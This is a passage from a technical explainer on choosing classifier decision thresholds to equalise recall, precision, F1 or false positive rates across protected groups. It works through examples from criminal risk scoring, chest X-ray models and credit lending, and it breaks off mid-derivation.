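# Setting decision thresholds so that a classifier performs similarly across protected groups

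## What a decision threshold does and how group performance is compared

A binary classifier sorts cases into two classes, such as spam and not spam, or tumour and no tumour. In most classifiers, a trained model gives each case a score, which is higher when the case looks more likely to be positive. Cases that score at or above a decision threshold are classified as positive, and the rest as negative.

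Whoever runs the classifier has to pick the threshold, and the choice can affect groups of people differently. The same threshold may catch most of the true cases among men but miss many among women, or raise far more false alarms in one ethnic group than in another. A protected group is a set of people who share a characteristic on which unequal treatment is a concern, such as sex, ethnicity or age band. Moving the threshold, or giving each group its own, is one of the easier ways to bring the groups' results closer together because it does not require a new model.

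### From score to decision

Google's teaching page *Thresholds and the confusion matrix* describes a spam filter that gives one email a score of 0.99 and another 0.51. A threshold of 0.5 sends both to the spam folder, while a threshold of 0.95 sends only the first.

Many programs use a threshold of 0.5 by default, which has only a narrow justification. *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026) states that 0.5 is optimal when scores estimate probabilities and the two kinds of error are equally bad. If a missed case is worse than a false alarm, the threshold should be lower. Predicting positive minimizes expected cost when the probability of a positive is at least c_FP / (c_FP + c_FN), where c_FP is the cost of a false alarm and c_FN the cost of a miss. If missing a tumour is nineteen times as bad as ordering a needless test, the threshold is 0.05. The manual for scikit-learn, a widely used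 Python library, includes an insurance example in *Tuning the decision threshold for class prediction* where the best threshold is about 0.02.

### The basic measures

Take 200 cases, of which 50 are truly positive. The base rate, the share of cases that are truly positive, is then 25%. Suppose that at a threshold of 0.5 the classifier gives these results:

| | Truly positive | Truly negative |
|---|---|---|
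| Classified as positive | 32 true positives (TP) | 12 false positives (FP) |
| Classified as negative | 18 false negatives (FN) | 138 true negatives (TN) |

This table is the confusion matrix, and all the usual measures come from its four cells.

- Precision is the share of positive classifications that are correct: TP / (TP + FP) = 32/44 = 0.727.
- Recall, also called the true positive rate or sensitivity, is the share of truly positive cases that the classifier finds: TP / (TP + FN) = 32/50 = 0.640.
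- The false positive rate is the share of truly negative cases that come out positive: FP / (FP + TN) = 12/150 = 0.080.
- F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall: 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 0.681. When the two are far apart, F1 lies nearer the lower one.
- Accuracy is the share of all classifications that are correct: (TP + TN) / total = 170/200 = 0.850.

Accuracy makes a classifier look better than it is when positives are rare. Predicting negative for all 200 cases here would give an accuracy of 0.750. Google gives a more extreme example, in which 1% of cases are positive and a model that never predicts a positive is 99% accurate.

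### What happens as the threshold rises

Raising the threshold turns some positive classifications into negative ones and never the reverse. These are the same 200 cases at five thresholds:

| Threshold | TP | FP | Precision | Recall | False positive rate | F1 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 46 | 39 | 0.541 | 0.920 | 0.260 | 0.681 | 0.785 |
| 0.4 | 37 | 18 | 0.673 | 0.740 | 0.120 | 0.705 | 0.845 |
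| 0.5 | 32 | 12 | 0.727 | 0.640 | 0.080 | 0.681 | 0.850 |
| 0.6 | 27 | 8 | 0.771 | 0.540 | 0.053 | 0.635 | 0.845 |
| 0.8 | 13 | 2 | 0.867 | 0.260 | 0.013 | 0.400 | 0.805 |

Raising the threshold can only lower recall and the false positive rate or leave them unchanged. As scikit-learn's *Precision-Recall* explains, the denominator of recall is the number of truly positive cases, which does not depend on the threshold, so only the numerator can change. The same reasoning applies to the false positive rate, whose denominator is the number of truly negative cases.

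Raising the threshold usually raises precision, but not always, because both parts of the fraction change. Precision usually rises because the lowest-scored cases drop out first, and more of them tend to be negative. If the scores are calibrated, meaning that 30% of the cases scored 0.3 are positive and likewise for every other score, then precision is on average the mean score of the cases above the threshold, and removing the lowest scores raises that mean. In a finite sample, precision can still fall. If the threshold went up slightly from 0.5 and the first two cases to drop out were true positives, precision would fall from 32/44 to 30/42, or from 0.727 to 0.714. Once the threshold is above every score, there are no positive classifications and precision is undefined.

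As the threshold rises, F1 usually rises and then falls. F1 equals 2TP divided by the number of truly positive cases plus the number of cases classified as positive. When a higher threshold drops a batch of cases from the positive classifications, F1 rises if the share of true positives in the batch is below half the current F1, and falls if the share is above half. Raising the threshold from 0.2 to 0.4 drops 30 cases, of which 9 (30%) are positive. This is less than half of the current F1 of 0.681, so F1 rises. Raising it from 0.4 to 0.5 drops 11 cases, of which 5 are positive, and F1 falls.

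The best threshold depends on the measure. Among these five thresholds, 0.4 gives the highest F1 and 0.5 gives the highest accuracy. F1 is the same to three decimals at 0.2 and 0.5, although the classifier misses 4 true cases at 0.2 and 18 at 0.5.

### Measuring the spread between groups

With two groups one can simply look at the gap. With more, some summary is necessary. Between-group variance is the variance of one performance measure over the groups:

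V = (1/K) × Σ (m_g − m̄)²

K is the number of groups, m_g is the value of the measure in group g, and m̄ is the mean of the K values. Each group counts equally regardless of size, unless weights are stated.

Suppose recall is 0.80 in group A, 0.74 in group B and 0.56 in group C. The mean is 0.70 and the deviations from it are 0.10, 0.04 and −0.14. Their squares add to 0.0312, so V is 0.0104. Its square root, the between-group standard deviation, is 0.102, which is easier to read because it is in the same units as recall. *Toward Fair Speech Technologies* (2026), a survey of bias in speech systems, gives the standard deviation in this form. Some authors divide by K − 1 instead of K, which here would make the variance 0.0156. The choice of divisor does not affect which thresholds give the smallest spread for a fixed set of groups, but it matters when comparing figures from two papers.

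There are several alternatives to the variance. The range is the highest group value minus the lowest. *OK Aura, Be Fair With Me* (2026), which tests detectors for the phrase that wakes a voice assistant, uses the range of F1 at a fixed threshold of 0.5. *When Fairness Metrics Disagree* (2026) uses both the range of accuracy and the accuracy of the worst group. The variance can also be weighted by group size. The next table shows how these four measures change when recall changes in one or more groups. The weighted variance is based on the assumption that groups A, B and C hold 60%, 30% and 10% of the truly positive cases.

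| Recall in A, B, C | Variance V | Range | Worst group | Size-weighted variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80, 0.74, 0.56 | 0.0104 | 0.24 | 0.56 | 0.0051 |
| 0.80, 0.56, 0.56 | 0.0128 | 0.24 | 0.56 | 0.0138 |
| 0.80, 0.68, 0.56 | 0.0096 | 0.24 | 0.56 | 0.0065 |
| 0.95, 0.74, 0.56 | 0.0254 | 0.39 | 0.56 | 0.0180 |
| 0.56, 0.56, 0.56 | 0 | 0 | 0.56 | 0 |

The range depends only on the two extreme groups, so group B can drop to C's level, as in the second row, without changing it. The variance, V, does change in that case. But V is lower in the third row than in the first, even though B's recall has fallen from 0.74 to 0.68 and no group has gained, because B is now nearer the middle. In the last row, every group is at the level of the worst, and both the variance and the range are zero. This is levelling down, making groups more equal by worsening results for the better-served without improving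 them for anyone else. *Toward Fair Speech Technologies* similarly warns that a narrow gap does not imply fairness if performance is poor for all groups.

The worst group's value helps guard against this, since it improves only when the worst result improves. But it is not enough on its own either, because it is 0.56 in every row of the table, including the fourth, where A's value is far higher.

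Another weakness of variance is that it becomes less sensitive to a single poorly performing group as the number of groups grows. If one group's recall is 0.30 below that of all the others, the between-group standard deviation is 0.141 with three groups but only 0.065 with twenty. The range is 0.30 in both cases. Anyone who reports V for many groups should probably also report the range and the worst group.

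Weighting groups by size makes the spread look smaller when the group that does badly is small. In the first row, C has by far the worst recall but a weight of only 10%, so the weighted variance is about half of V, even though C accounts for over three quarters of that weighted variance. For recall, the natural weights are the groups' shares of truly positive cases, because the weighted mean is then the overall recall. Weighting makes sense if the aim is to describe how much results vary across the population. It is a poor default for protected groups, where a large part of the worry is that an average will hide a small group's bad results. The term "between-group variance" can also cause confusion, because in health statistics it means the weighted version. WHO's *Annex 11. Overview of summary measures of health inequality* defines it as the sum of squared deviations, each multiplied by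 the group's population share.

### Two other kinds of variance

Papers on classifiers report variances of other sorts, and it is easy to confuse them with the spread between groups.

Measured performance can differ between groups because of sampling variation. A recall of 0.70 based on 50 truly positive cases would be somewhat different with another 50. *De-biasing "bias" measurement* (Lum, Zhang and Bower, 2022) shows that the observed between-group variance, calculated with a divisor of K − 1 for K groups, is on average the true variance plus the mean of the groups' sampling variances. Suppose three groups each have a true recall of exactly 0.70 and 50 truly positive cases. The sampling variance of each recall is 0.7 × 0.3 / 50 = 0.0042, so the expected between-group variance is also 0.0042, equivalent to a standard deviation of about 0.065, even though the groups' true recall is the same.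 In the paper's simulations, the range, the ratio of highest to lowest and the mean absolute deviation also overstated disparities.

The other is variation over training runs. Training usually involves randomness, so researchers repeat it with different random seeds. *Overcoming the Resolution Limit*, for instance, retrained its models five times at each of nine thresholds from 0.1 to 0.9. The spread across runs measures how repeatable the training is. It can be tiny even when performance differs widely between groups, if every run produces a model that performs poorly on the same group.

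### One threshold for everyone, or one for each group

A shared threshold applies the same cut-off to every group. It might be the value that works best when all cases are pooled, or a compromise between the groups' own best values, such as their mean or median. Moving it shifts every group's recall in the same direction but by different amounts, so the gaps in recall between groups can change.

Tuning a single decision threshold for fairness may not change results much. *Fairness Theatre* (2026), a study of early warning systems controlled by outside vendors, tried a method that chooses the threshold that maximises a weighted sum of fairness and accuracy. With a weight of 0.3 on fairness, the threshold moved from about 0.50 to between 0.39 and 0.46, depending on the attribute, and the results differed only modestly from the baseline. *Fairness Theatre* argues that this is because one threshold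 cannot equalise the share of positive classifications across groups with different base rates. The finding is a reason for modest expectations, but it does not settle the matter for recall, precision or F1, which are different targets.

Group-specific thresholds give each group its own cut-off on the scores of the same classifier. If the threshold is 0.45 for one group and 0.55 for another, two people who both score 0.50 get different decisions. Separate thresholds allow much finer control, but the law may restrict them because they can treat people with the same score differently. Software for setting them is easy to find. *BiMi Sheets* (2025) describes ThresholdOptimizer, a tool in the open-source library Fairlearn that generates all possible thresholds for each group and keeps the combination that performs best under a chosen fairness condition.

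Both approaches are applied after training. Caton and Haas (2020), in *Fairness in Machine Learning*, class such methods as post-processing and point out that they need only the model's predictions and each person's group, so they can be used on a system whose inner workings are hidden. The threshold only decides where in each group's ranking the yes answers stop, leaving the scores and the ranking unchanged. If the model ranks one group's cases badly, with many actual positives near the bottom, no threshold will fix the ranking.

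Adjusting thresholds by group after training goes back to Hardt, Price and Srebro's *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (2016). Their main target was equalised odds, which requires all groups to have the same recall and the same false positive rate. Where one fixed threshold per group cannot achieve this, their method gives a group two thresholds and decides the cases between them at random. They also proposed a looser condition, equal recall alone, which needs only one fixed threshold per group. Group-specific thresholds are still in use, and *Trade-offs Between Individual and Group Fairness in Machine Learning* (2026) lists them among the methods for equalising error rates.

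## Choosing whether precision, recall or F1 should be equal

Making a classifier perform similarly across groups requires choosing which measure to equalize, and that choice can determine whether a group's threshold goes up or down. The Bipartisan Policy Center's *Framing the AI Fairness Question?* describes a simulated college that uses a classifier to predict which applicants would graduate. Students in group B graduate less often than students in group A because fewer of them went to the better high school. The college has to raise B's threshold to bring B's precision up to A's, so that a smaller share of the students it expects to graduate drop out. But it has to lower B's threshold to bring B's recall up to A's, so that it overlooks fewer students who would have graduated.

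### Which errors matter, and to whom

If recall is unequal, the classifier misses a larger share of true cases in one group than in another. If precision is unequal, a larger share of its positive classifications are wrong in one group. Which is worse depends mainly on what happens to people after they are classified as positive.

A city might use a classifier to find households at risk of homelessness and offer them help. A household that gets help it did not need is no worse off, but one that the classifier misses may lose its home, so recall is the natural metric to equalise. If the city uses a classifier to choose homes for inspections that can end in fines, false positives matter more, because they burden people who have done nothing wrong.

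Saleiro, Kuester and colleagues (2018) make the same distinction in *Aequitas*, a toolkit for auditing classifiers. When a flag leads to help, they recommend comparing the groups' false negative rates (1 − recall) or false omission rates (the share of unflagged people who are truly positive). When it leads to a penalty, they recommend comparing false positive rates or the share of flags that are wrong (1 − precision).

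For penalties, that still leaves a choice between precision and the false positive rate. An official acting on a flag needs to know how likely it is to be right, which is precision, while an innocent person cares about the chance of being flagged, which is the false positive rate. Equal precision does not protect innocent people equally across groups. *Understanding Unfairness in Fraud Detection through Model and Data Bias Interactions* (2022) points out that when groups have equal precision but different base rates, the group with more fraud tends to have more false positives and fewer false negatives.

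The best measure to equalize may also depend on how the classifier is used. In *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, a study of tools that predict reoffending, Chouldechova (2017) notes that a high-risk label can lead to a stricter penalty in one setting and something closer to a benefit in another.

Limited capacity also complicates the choice. Saleiro and colleagues audited a project in which a US city had 150 places on a programme to prevent reoffending and about 400,000 people to choose from. They compared false omission rates instead of recall, because 150 places could reach under 1% of the true cases. The rate was 5.6% for African Americans and 3.5% for white people, which they counted as a disparity against African Americans.

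That conclusion looks doubtful. When a programme selects so few people, almost everyone is unflagged, so the false omission rate is nearly the same as the base rate. Even giving all 150 places to African Americans would have lowered their false omission rate by less than 0.2 percentage points. Comparing places with need would have been more informative. The audit's figures imply about 1.0 place per 100 true cases among African Americans and 0.8 among white people, a slight difference in favour of African Americans.

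### Why F1 depends on the base rate

F1 combines precision and recall, but its value depends on how common positive cases are in each group.

Let p be a group's base rate, R its recall and F its false positive rate. As shares of the whole group, the true positives are pR and the false positives are (1 − p)F. F1 is twice the true positives divided by the sum of the truly positive cases and the cases classified as positive, so

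F1 = 2pR / (pR + (1 − p)F + p)

*Area under the ROC Curve has the Most Consistent Evaluation* (2024) gives the same relation in another form. The first two rows below apply it to two groups with identical recall and false positive rates.

| | Base rate | Recall | False positive rate | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 40% | 0.80 | 0.100 | 0.842 | 0.821 |
| Group B | 10% | 0.80 | 0.100 | 0.471 | 0.593 |
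| Group B, matched to A's F1 | 10% | 0.80 | 0.017 | 0.842 | 0.821 |
| Group A, matched to B's F1 | 40% | 0.80 | 0.600 | 0.471 | 0.593 |

Per 1,000 people in each group, the classifier makes 320 correct and 60 false flags in group A, and 80 correct and 90 false flags in group B. Recall and the false positive rate are the same in both groups, yet F1 is 0.23 higher in group A. The last two rows show two ways to equalize F1 while keeping recall at 0.80: lowering B's false positive rate to a sixth of A's, or raising A's to six times B's.

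In practice, changing a threshold moves recall and the false positive rate together, which makes the problem worse. Suppose that in both groups the scores of positive cases follow one normal curve and those of negative cases follow another of the same width, placed so that one threshold gives the recall and false positive rate in the first two rows. The highest F1 possible for group B is then about 0.64. Matching that F1 in group A requires either raising A's threshold until the classifier misses about half of A's positive cases, or lowering it until the classifier flags nearly three quarters of A's negative cases. Either change is levelling down, even though the classifier separates positives from negatives equally well in both groups.

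The same F1 can also be a good result in one group and a poor one in another. Flagging everybody gives an F1 of 2p / (1 + p), which is 0.571 in group A and 0.182 in group B. An F1 of 0.593 is therefore only slightly better than flagging everybody in group A, but much better than doing so in group B.

*On Model Evaluation under Non-constant Class Imbalance* (2020) shows that base rates can even change which of two classifiers looks better. Suppose a second classifier has a recall of 0.60 and a false positive rate of 0.03 in both groups. Its F1 is 0.729 in group A, below the first classifier's 0.821, but 0.642 in group B, above the first classifier's 0.593. Someone comparing the two classifiers' F1 in each group might conclude that the second favours B, although its recall and false positive rate are the same in both groups.

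F1 can be useful when true negatives are hard to count or do not matter, as when detecting one phrase in continuous audio. *Balanced Accuracy* (2025), a paper on using language models as judges, points out that F1 ignores true negatives. This makes F1 a poor choice for classifiers used to impose penalties, where much of the task is leaving innocent people alone.

### Why precision, recall and the false positive rate cannot all be equal

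It would be convenient to avoid the choice by equalising everything. When base rates differ, simple arithmetic usually rules this out. For every true positive there are (1 − precision) / precision false positives. True positives make up pR of the group, and truly negative cases make up 1 − p, so

F = (p / (1 − p)) × ((1 − precision) / precision) × R

If two groups have the same precision and recall but different base rates, their false positive rates must differ, because the false positive rate depends on the base rate as well as on precision and recall.

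Chouldechova used this equation to explain a dispute about COMPAS, a commercial tool that scores defendants' risk of reoffending. The news organisation ProPublica had found that among people who did not reoffend, black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to be labelled high-risk. Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, answered that its high-risk labels were about equally reliable for both groups. Both findings can be true because the groups reoffended at different rates. In data on 6,150 defendants from Broward County, Florida, 51% of black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended. At those rates, equal precision and equal recall would make the false positive rate 1.63 times as high for black defendants, whatever the precision. The actual gap was wider, partly because recall was also higher for black defendants.

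Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a related result about scores before any threshold is applied. They considered three conditions: scores are calibrated within each group, the average score of truly positive people is the same in every group, and so is the average score of truly negative people. Calibration makes a group's average score equal to its base rate, p. If a is the average score of the group's positive cases and b that of its negative cases, then pa + (1 − p)b = p, so b = (p / (1 − p)) × (1 − a). Two groups with different base rates can share the same a and b only if a is 1 and b is 0, which means every score is exactly right. They also showed that meeting the conditions approximately requires nearly equal base rates or nearly perfect prediction.

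For yes-or-no decisions, the exceptions are slightly broader. Precision, recall and the false positive rate can all be equal across groups if the base rates are equal, or if the classifier makes no false positives in any group, even if it misses some true cases. The only other exception is a useless classifier that finds no true cases.

Two of the three measures can be equal without such luck. *Maximal Combinations of Fairness Definitions* (Defrance and De Bie, 2025) examines seven common fairness conditions and finds that any two can hold together when base rates differ, but only five of the 35 possible sets of three can. In the table above, group A and the matched version of group B have equal precision and recall, and therefore equal F1, but their false positive rates are 0.100 and 0.017. The Bipartisan Policy Center therefore goes too far in calling equal precision and equal recall effectively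 mutually exclusive.

Their result is about which confusion matrices are possible, but a real classifier may not be able to produce them. As a group's threshold moves, its precision and recall follow a curve, and two groups can match on both only where their curves meet. Even precision alone can be awkward to match. *Fair Decisions from Calibrated Scores* (2026) notes that thresholding calibrated scores generally gives groups unequal precision, and it provides a method for equalising precision exactly. For example, if half of one group's flagged cases score 0.6 and half score 0.9, its precision is 0.75, while a group whose flagged cases all score 0.6 has a precision of 0.60.

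Small differences between groups may be acceptable, and allowing them makes it much easier to nearly equalize several measures at once. Bell, Bynum and colleagues (2023), in *The Possibility of Fairness*, counted the combinations of precision, recall and false positive rate that two groups could have on a grid of values. With a tolerance of 5 percentage points on each measure, they found 1,116 combinations for base rates of 40% and 50%, but only 42 for base rates of 10% and 50%. They concluded that near-equality on all three measures is often possible when base rates differ by less than 20 percentage points.

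At the COMPAS base rates, if precision were 0.65 and recall 0.60 in both groups, the false positive rates would be 34% for black defendants and 21% for white defendants. If precision were instead 0.675 and recall 0.575 for black defendants, and both were 0.625 for white defendants, the false positive rates would be 29% and 24%. None of these three measures would then differ by more than 5 points between the groups.

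This result is encouraging, but it does not show that setting thresholds can meet the conditions. In experiments on five real datasets, Bell and colleagues used the known outcomes to look for sets of people whose selection would meet them. Someone setting thresholds has to use the classifier's ranking.

### Equal F1 with opposite errors

Even when base rates are the same, equal F1 can go with very different treatment. Precision and recall enter F1 symmetrically, so swapping them leaves it unchanged. Consider two groups of 1,000 people, each with 200 true cases:

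| | Precision | Recall | F1 | Missed true cases | False positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group X | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.643 | 100 | 11 |
| Group Y | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.643 | 20 | 180 |

The between-group variance of F1 is zero. If a flag leads to treatment for a serious illness, group X is much worse off, because half of its sick members go untreated. If a flag leads to a fraud investigation, group Y is much worse off, because investigators pursue about sixteen times as many innocent people there as in group X.

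Choosing thresholds to equalise F1 across groups can leave their precision and recall very different. F1 usually rises and then falls as the threshold goes up, so a group can often reach a given F1 at two thresholds, a low one with high recall and a high one with high precision. A search based only on F1 may pick the low threshold for one group and the high threshold for another. Anyone who equalises F1 should at least report precision and recall for each group as well.

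### How much the measures disagree in practice

*When Fairness Metrics Disagree* tries to measure the conflict on a real task. The study used FaceNet, a face recognition model, to decide whether two photographs from a public collection showed the same person. It compared accuracy, false positive rates and false negative rates across four groups, and combined the disagreements between these measures into an index, where zero means perfect agreement. Half of the index comes from differences in the measures' rescaled values and half from differences in how they rank the groups.

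The index fell only from 1.14 to 1.10 as the threshold rose from 0.20 to 0.28. With a second model, ArcFace, it ranged from 1.05 to 0.99. The study concludes that disagreement is substantial and does not depend on the model.

These numbers are weak evidence because the study grouped people by the first letter of their names rather than by a demographic trait, and it reports no significance tests. In its printed results, all three measures also rank the four groups in the same order, with accuracy falling from 0.90 in the first group to 0.83 in the last as both error rates rise steadily. The formula does not account for high accuracy being good and high error rates being bad, so applied literally to these results, it gives an index of about 0.91 despite that agreement.

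The printed accuracies are also impossible given the error rates. A group with a false positive rate of 0.05 and a false negative rate of 0.03 must have an accuracy between 0.95 and 0.97, but the printed figure is 0.90.

The study's more useful finding is that, at high thresholds, the gap in false positive rates approached zero while the gap in false negative rates approached one. The first result is expected, because a strict enough threshold produces almost no false positives in any group. Someone who checked only false positives could call such a system fair even though it rejected most genuine matches in one group and few in another.

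### A lending model judged by precision alone

*Improving Fairness in Credit Lending Models Using Subgroup Threshold Optimization* (Ying and Thomas, 2024) gives an example of relying on one measure. It uses data from Home Credit, an international consumer lender, to predict which borrowers would default. A positive classification is a predicted default, so the borrower is refused. One experiment grouped borrowers with similar characteristics into four clusters and gave each cluster its own threshold to make precision more similar across them.

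| Cluster | Precision at 0.50 | New threshold | Precision at new threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| C0 | 0.675 | 0.65 | 0.766 |
| C1 | 0.717 | 0.60 | 0.760 |
| C2 | 0.760 | 0.55 | 0.768 |
| C3 | 0.726 | 0.60 | 0.766 |

The gap between the highest and lowest precision fell from 8.5 percentage points to 0.8. In another experiment, raising the threshold for women from 0.50 to 0.65 raised their precision from 0.684 to 0.764, close to the men's 0.771. (The paper gives this improvement as 117.5%, but the figures imply about 11.7%.)

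Ying and Thomas never report recall, which here is the share of future defaulters whom the lender refuses. Every threshold in the table went up, so recall cannot have risen in any cluster and probably fell in all of them. The paper does not show by how much, or whether the gaps in recall widened. Their method requires that precision not fall for the best-performing group or overall, but it does not limit lost recall, so it will tend to favour higher thresholds.

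The change does applicants some good, since a higher threshold cannot cause any new refusals. It harms the lender and borrowers who take on loans they cannot repay.

The paper also takes women's lower precision to mean that the model wrongly refuses creditworthy women more often than creditworthy men, but precision alone can't show this. The share of creditworthy applicants refused is the false positive rate, which also depends on recall and the default rate. Suppose that 10% of men and 6% of women defaulted, and that recall was 0.60 for both. With the original precision figures, the model would refuse 2.0% of creditworthy men and 1.8% of creditworthy women, even though precision was lower for women.

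### Fixing the choice in advance

All this suggests a procedure for choosing the measure.

1. **Name the harm.** Write down what a flag leads to, who suffers if it is wrong and who suffers if the classifier misses a case. If nobody can say this in a few plain sentences, it is too early to choose thresholds.

2. **Choose one primary measure.** If the main harm is missing people who need something, equalise recall. If it is penalising innocent people, equalise the false positive rate. Precision fits where the worry is that officials will act on less reliable flags for one group. F1 should rarely be the primary measure when base rates differ. Decide as well how to measure the spread and how large a gap is tolerable.

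3. **Set floors for the other measures.** These should apply to every group, so that nobody can achieve equality by making one group's results very bad. The equation for F gives a quick check on whether they are realistic. With recall at a floor of 0.80 and precision at a floor of 0.40, a group with a base rate of 20% can have a false positive rate of up to 30%. A group with a base rate of 5% needs one of about 6% or less. If the classifier cannot manage that at a recall of 0.80, it will fail one of the floors at any threshold. The same precision floor also protects innocent people much less in the group with the higher base rate, so penalties need a separate ceiling on the false positive rate.

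4. **Fix all of this before seeing results by group.** With several measures and many possible thresholds, it is often easy to find some combination that looks equal, and tempting to discover afterwards that it was the right one.

A written record makes the last step easier to enforce. *AI Fairness in Practice* (Leslie, Rincón and colleagues, 2023), an Alan Turing Institute workbook for British public bodies, recommends publishing a "Fairness Position Statement" that gives the chosen measures and the reasons for them in non-technical language. Adding a date, the tolerable gap and the floors would let outsiders check whether the results met the standard the team had set beforehand.

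## Finding out why performance differs between groups

A team may find that its chosen measure differs widely between groups. Whether a new threshold can close the gap depends on the cause. One group's scores may be consistently too low or too high. Base rates may differ. The classifier may rank one group's cases less accurately, or one group's labels may contain more errors. These causes can occur together, and the remedy for one can make another worse.

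### What the plots show

Four kinds of plot, drawn separately for each group, help to find the cause.

- A score histogram shows where the scores lie. It is best to draw one for positive cases and one for negative cases.
- A ROC curve plots recall against the false positive rate at every threshold. The area under it (AUROC) is the chance that a random positive case scores higher than a random negative one. It measures ranking alone, with 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect ranking.
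- A precision-recall curve plots precision against recall at every threshold.
- A calibration plot sorts cases into bands by score and shows the share of each band that is truly positive. Calibrated scores lie on the diagonal.

The table describes the plots for the affected group, compared with a group that has no such problem.

| Cause | Histograms | ROC curve | Precision-recall curve | Calibration plot | Remedy |
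|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scores too low | Positives and negatives both further left | Same curve, different point at the shared threshold | Same curve if base rates match, different point | Above the diagonal | Recalibrate the group's scores or lower its threshold |
| Lower base rate, calibrated scores | Both further left | Often much the same curve, different point | Lower | On the diagonal | No fault in the scores to fix; decide whether equal rates justify extra errors |
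| Poorer ranking | Positives and negatives overlap more | Lower | Lower | Possibly on the diagonal | Better data, better features or a new model |
| Some true positives recorded as negative | More high scores among supposed negatives | Lower | Lower | Below the diagonal | Correct the labels first |

Scores that are too low and a lower base rate look alike in the histograms and ROC curves. Only the calibration plot shows which of the two is present, so the analysis needs to include it.

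### Scores that are too low for one group

Changing a group's threshold works best when its performance differs because the classifier scores everyone in the group lower by the same amount. Group A in the earlier example has a base rate of 40%, and at the shared threshold its recall is 0.80 and its false positive rate is 0.10. Suppose group C is identical except that the classifier scores everyone in it lower, by half the standard deviation of the scores within each class. At the shared threshold, C's recall is 0.63 and its false positive rate is 0.04. Lowering C's threshold by the same half standard deviation gives it the same recall, false positive rate, precision and F1 as A.

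If one group has both the lowest recall and the lowest false positive rate, that is a sign of such a shift. Lotfinia, Truhn and colleagues (2026), in *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models*, looked for this pattern in 117 chest radiograph models, one for each pairing of nine public image encoders, which turn a picture into a list of numbers, with 13 findings such as a collapsed lung. Each model was a logistic regression on the encoder's output and used the same threshold for all patients, set to give a recall of 0.80 on validation images. Two of the test collections, MIMIC-CXR and CheXpert, come from US hospitals and record race. The significance tests resampled patients rather than images, because images of the same person are not independent.

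In MIMIC-CXR, the false positive rate differed significantly by race in 107 of the 117 models, but the AUROC did not differ significantly in any of them. The median gap between the groups with the highest and lowest rates was 12 false positives per 100 radiographs without the finding. In 60 models, the same race group had both the lowest false positive rate and the lowest recall, compared with about 29 expected if the groups' rankings on the two metrics were unrelated. Among patients under 40, Hispanic or Latino patients had a median false positive rate of 13% and a median recall of 50%, compared with 28% and 70% for white patients.

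This pattern suggests that the groups' scores lie at different levels, but that the classifier ranks patients about equally well within each group. Changing how the encoders were trained made little difference. The median gap in false positive rates within hospitals was about 9 points for encoders trained on the natural mix of patients, nearly 10 for those trained on a race-balanced set, and 9 for an encoder with random weights. So it seems sensible to examine the threshold before retraining, as Lotfinia and colleagues recommend.

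The evidence has some weaknesses. All the models share the same test patients, so 60 models do not provide 60 independent confirmations, and in CheXpert the count was only 48, against 39 expected. No race difference in recall was significant in either hospital. The study also does not show that ranking is equal across groups. The median AUROC gap in MIMIC-CXR was 0.060, and a gap typically had to exceed about 0.082 to be significant, even before correction for multiple tests. Lotfinia and colleagues did not try separate thresholds, and they point out that a significant difference does not identify its cause.

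Performance may differ between groups because their make-up differs. Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models*, used the same two collections and trained a neural network to recognise, among other things, radiographs with no finding. In MIMIC-CXR, 36% of Black patients' test scans and 29% of white patients' had that label. At a shared threshold, the false positive rate was 0.25 for Black patients and 0.19 for white patients. After they resampled the test set to match the groups on age and disease prevalence, the rates were 0.21 and 0.20.

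For pleural effusion, or fluid around the lungs, the same correction barely narrowed the gap in false positive rates. The rates were 0.15 for Black patients and 0.22 for white patients before the correction, and 0.16 and 0.22 after it. Differences in the mix of patients therefore explain little of this gap, although they explain most of the previous one for the same network in the same hospital.

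### Different base rates

Lower scores for one group are not by themselves evidence of a fault. Calibrated scores average out to a group's base rate, so a group with a smaller proportion of positive cases should have lower scores on average.

With such scores there is a strong argument for a shared threshold. Cruz and Hardt (2023) prove in *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness* that the cost-minimising threshold given earlier, c_FP / (c_FP + c_FN), is then the same for every group. Calibration means that among the cases in a group that score exactly t, a share t are positive. Flagging one of these cases therefore costs (1 − t) × c_FP on average, and not flagging it costs t × c_FN. The two costs are equal when t is at the threshold, and flagging costs less above it and more below it. A group's base rate affects how many cases have each score, but that number multiplies both costs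 equally and so doesn't change which is lower. The same is true of every other difference between groups except the costs of errors, so the best threshold differs by group only if those costs do.

Error rates can still be far apart at that threshold. Group B in the earlier example has a base rate of 10% and the same ROC curve as group A. Suppose someone converts both groups' scores into calibrated probabilities, and that the two errors are equally costly. The best threshold is then 0.5 for both groups:

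| | Threshold | Recall | False positive rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 0.50 | 0.81 | 0.105 | 0.84 |
| Group B | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.018 | 0.76 |
| Group B, matched to A's recall | 0.14 | 0.81 | 0.105 | 0.46 |

Lowering the threshold for B can close the gap in recall, but only by flagging people in B who have a one-in-seven chance of being positive. More than half of the people flagged in B are then false positives. This may be justified if the flag leads to help, but that is a value judgment, and lowering the threshold does not correct a fault in the score.

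A classifier's scores may also not reflect the difference in base rates, which can produce the earlier pattern of matching error rates but unequal precision and F1. Scores for the group with the lower base rate are then too high, so its calibration curve lies below the diagonal.

*Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* (2025) argues that equal performance is an unreliable measure of fairness when the data represent the populations accurately and the populations really differ. It recommends stating one's causal assumptions and weighting the data to control for differences between the groups. It also warns that if selection bias has made the data unrepresentative, comparisons between groups may be invalid without an explicit assumption about how the bias arose.

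### Why the best threshold for F1 differs between groups

The result about a common threshold does not apply to F1, because F1 does not give each error a fixed weight. *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score* (Lipton, Elkan and Naryanaswamy, 2014) shows that on calibrated scores, the best threshold for F1 is half the best F1 the classifier can reach.

The derivation starts from the rule given earlier, that flagging a few more cases raises F1 only if the share of positives among them is above half the current F1. The rule holds because the new F1 is a weighted average of the old F1 and twice that share. At the best threshold, neither a small step up nor a small step down helps. The cases right at the threshold must then be positive with a probability of half the best F1. On calibrated scores that probability is the score itself, so

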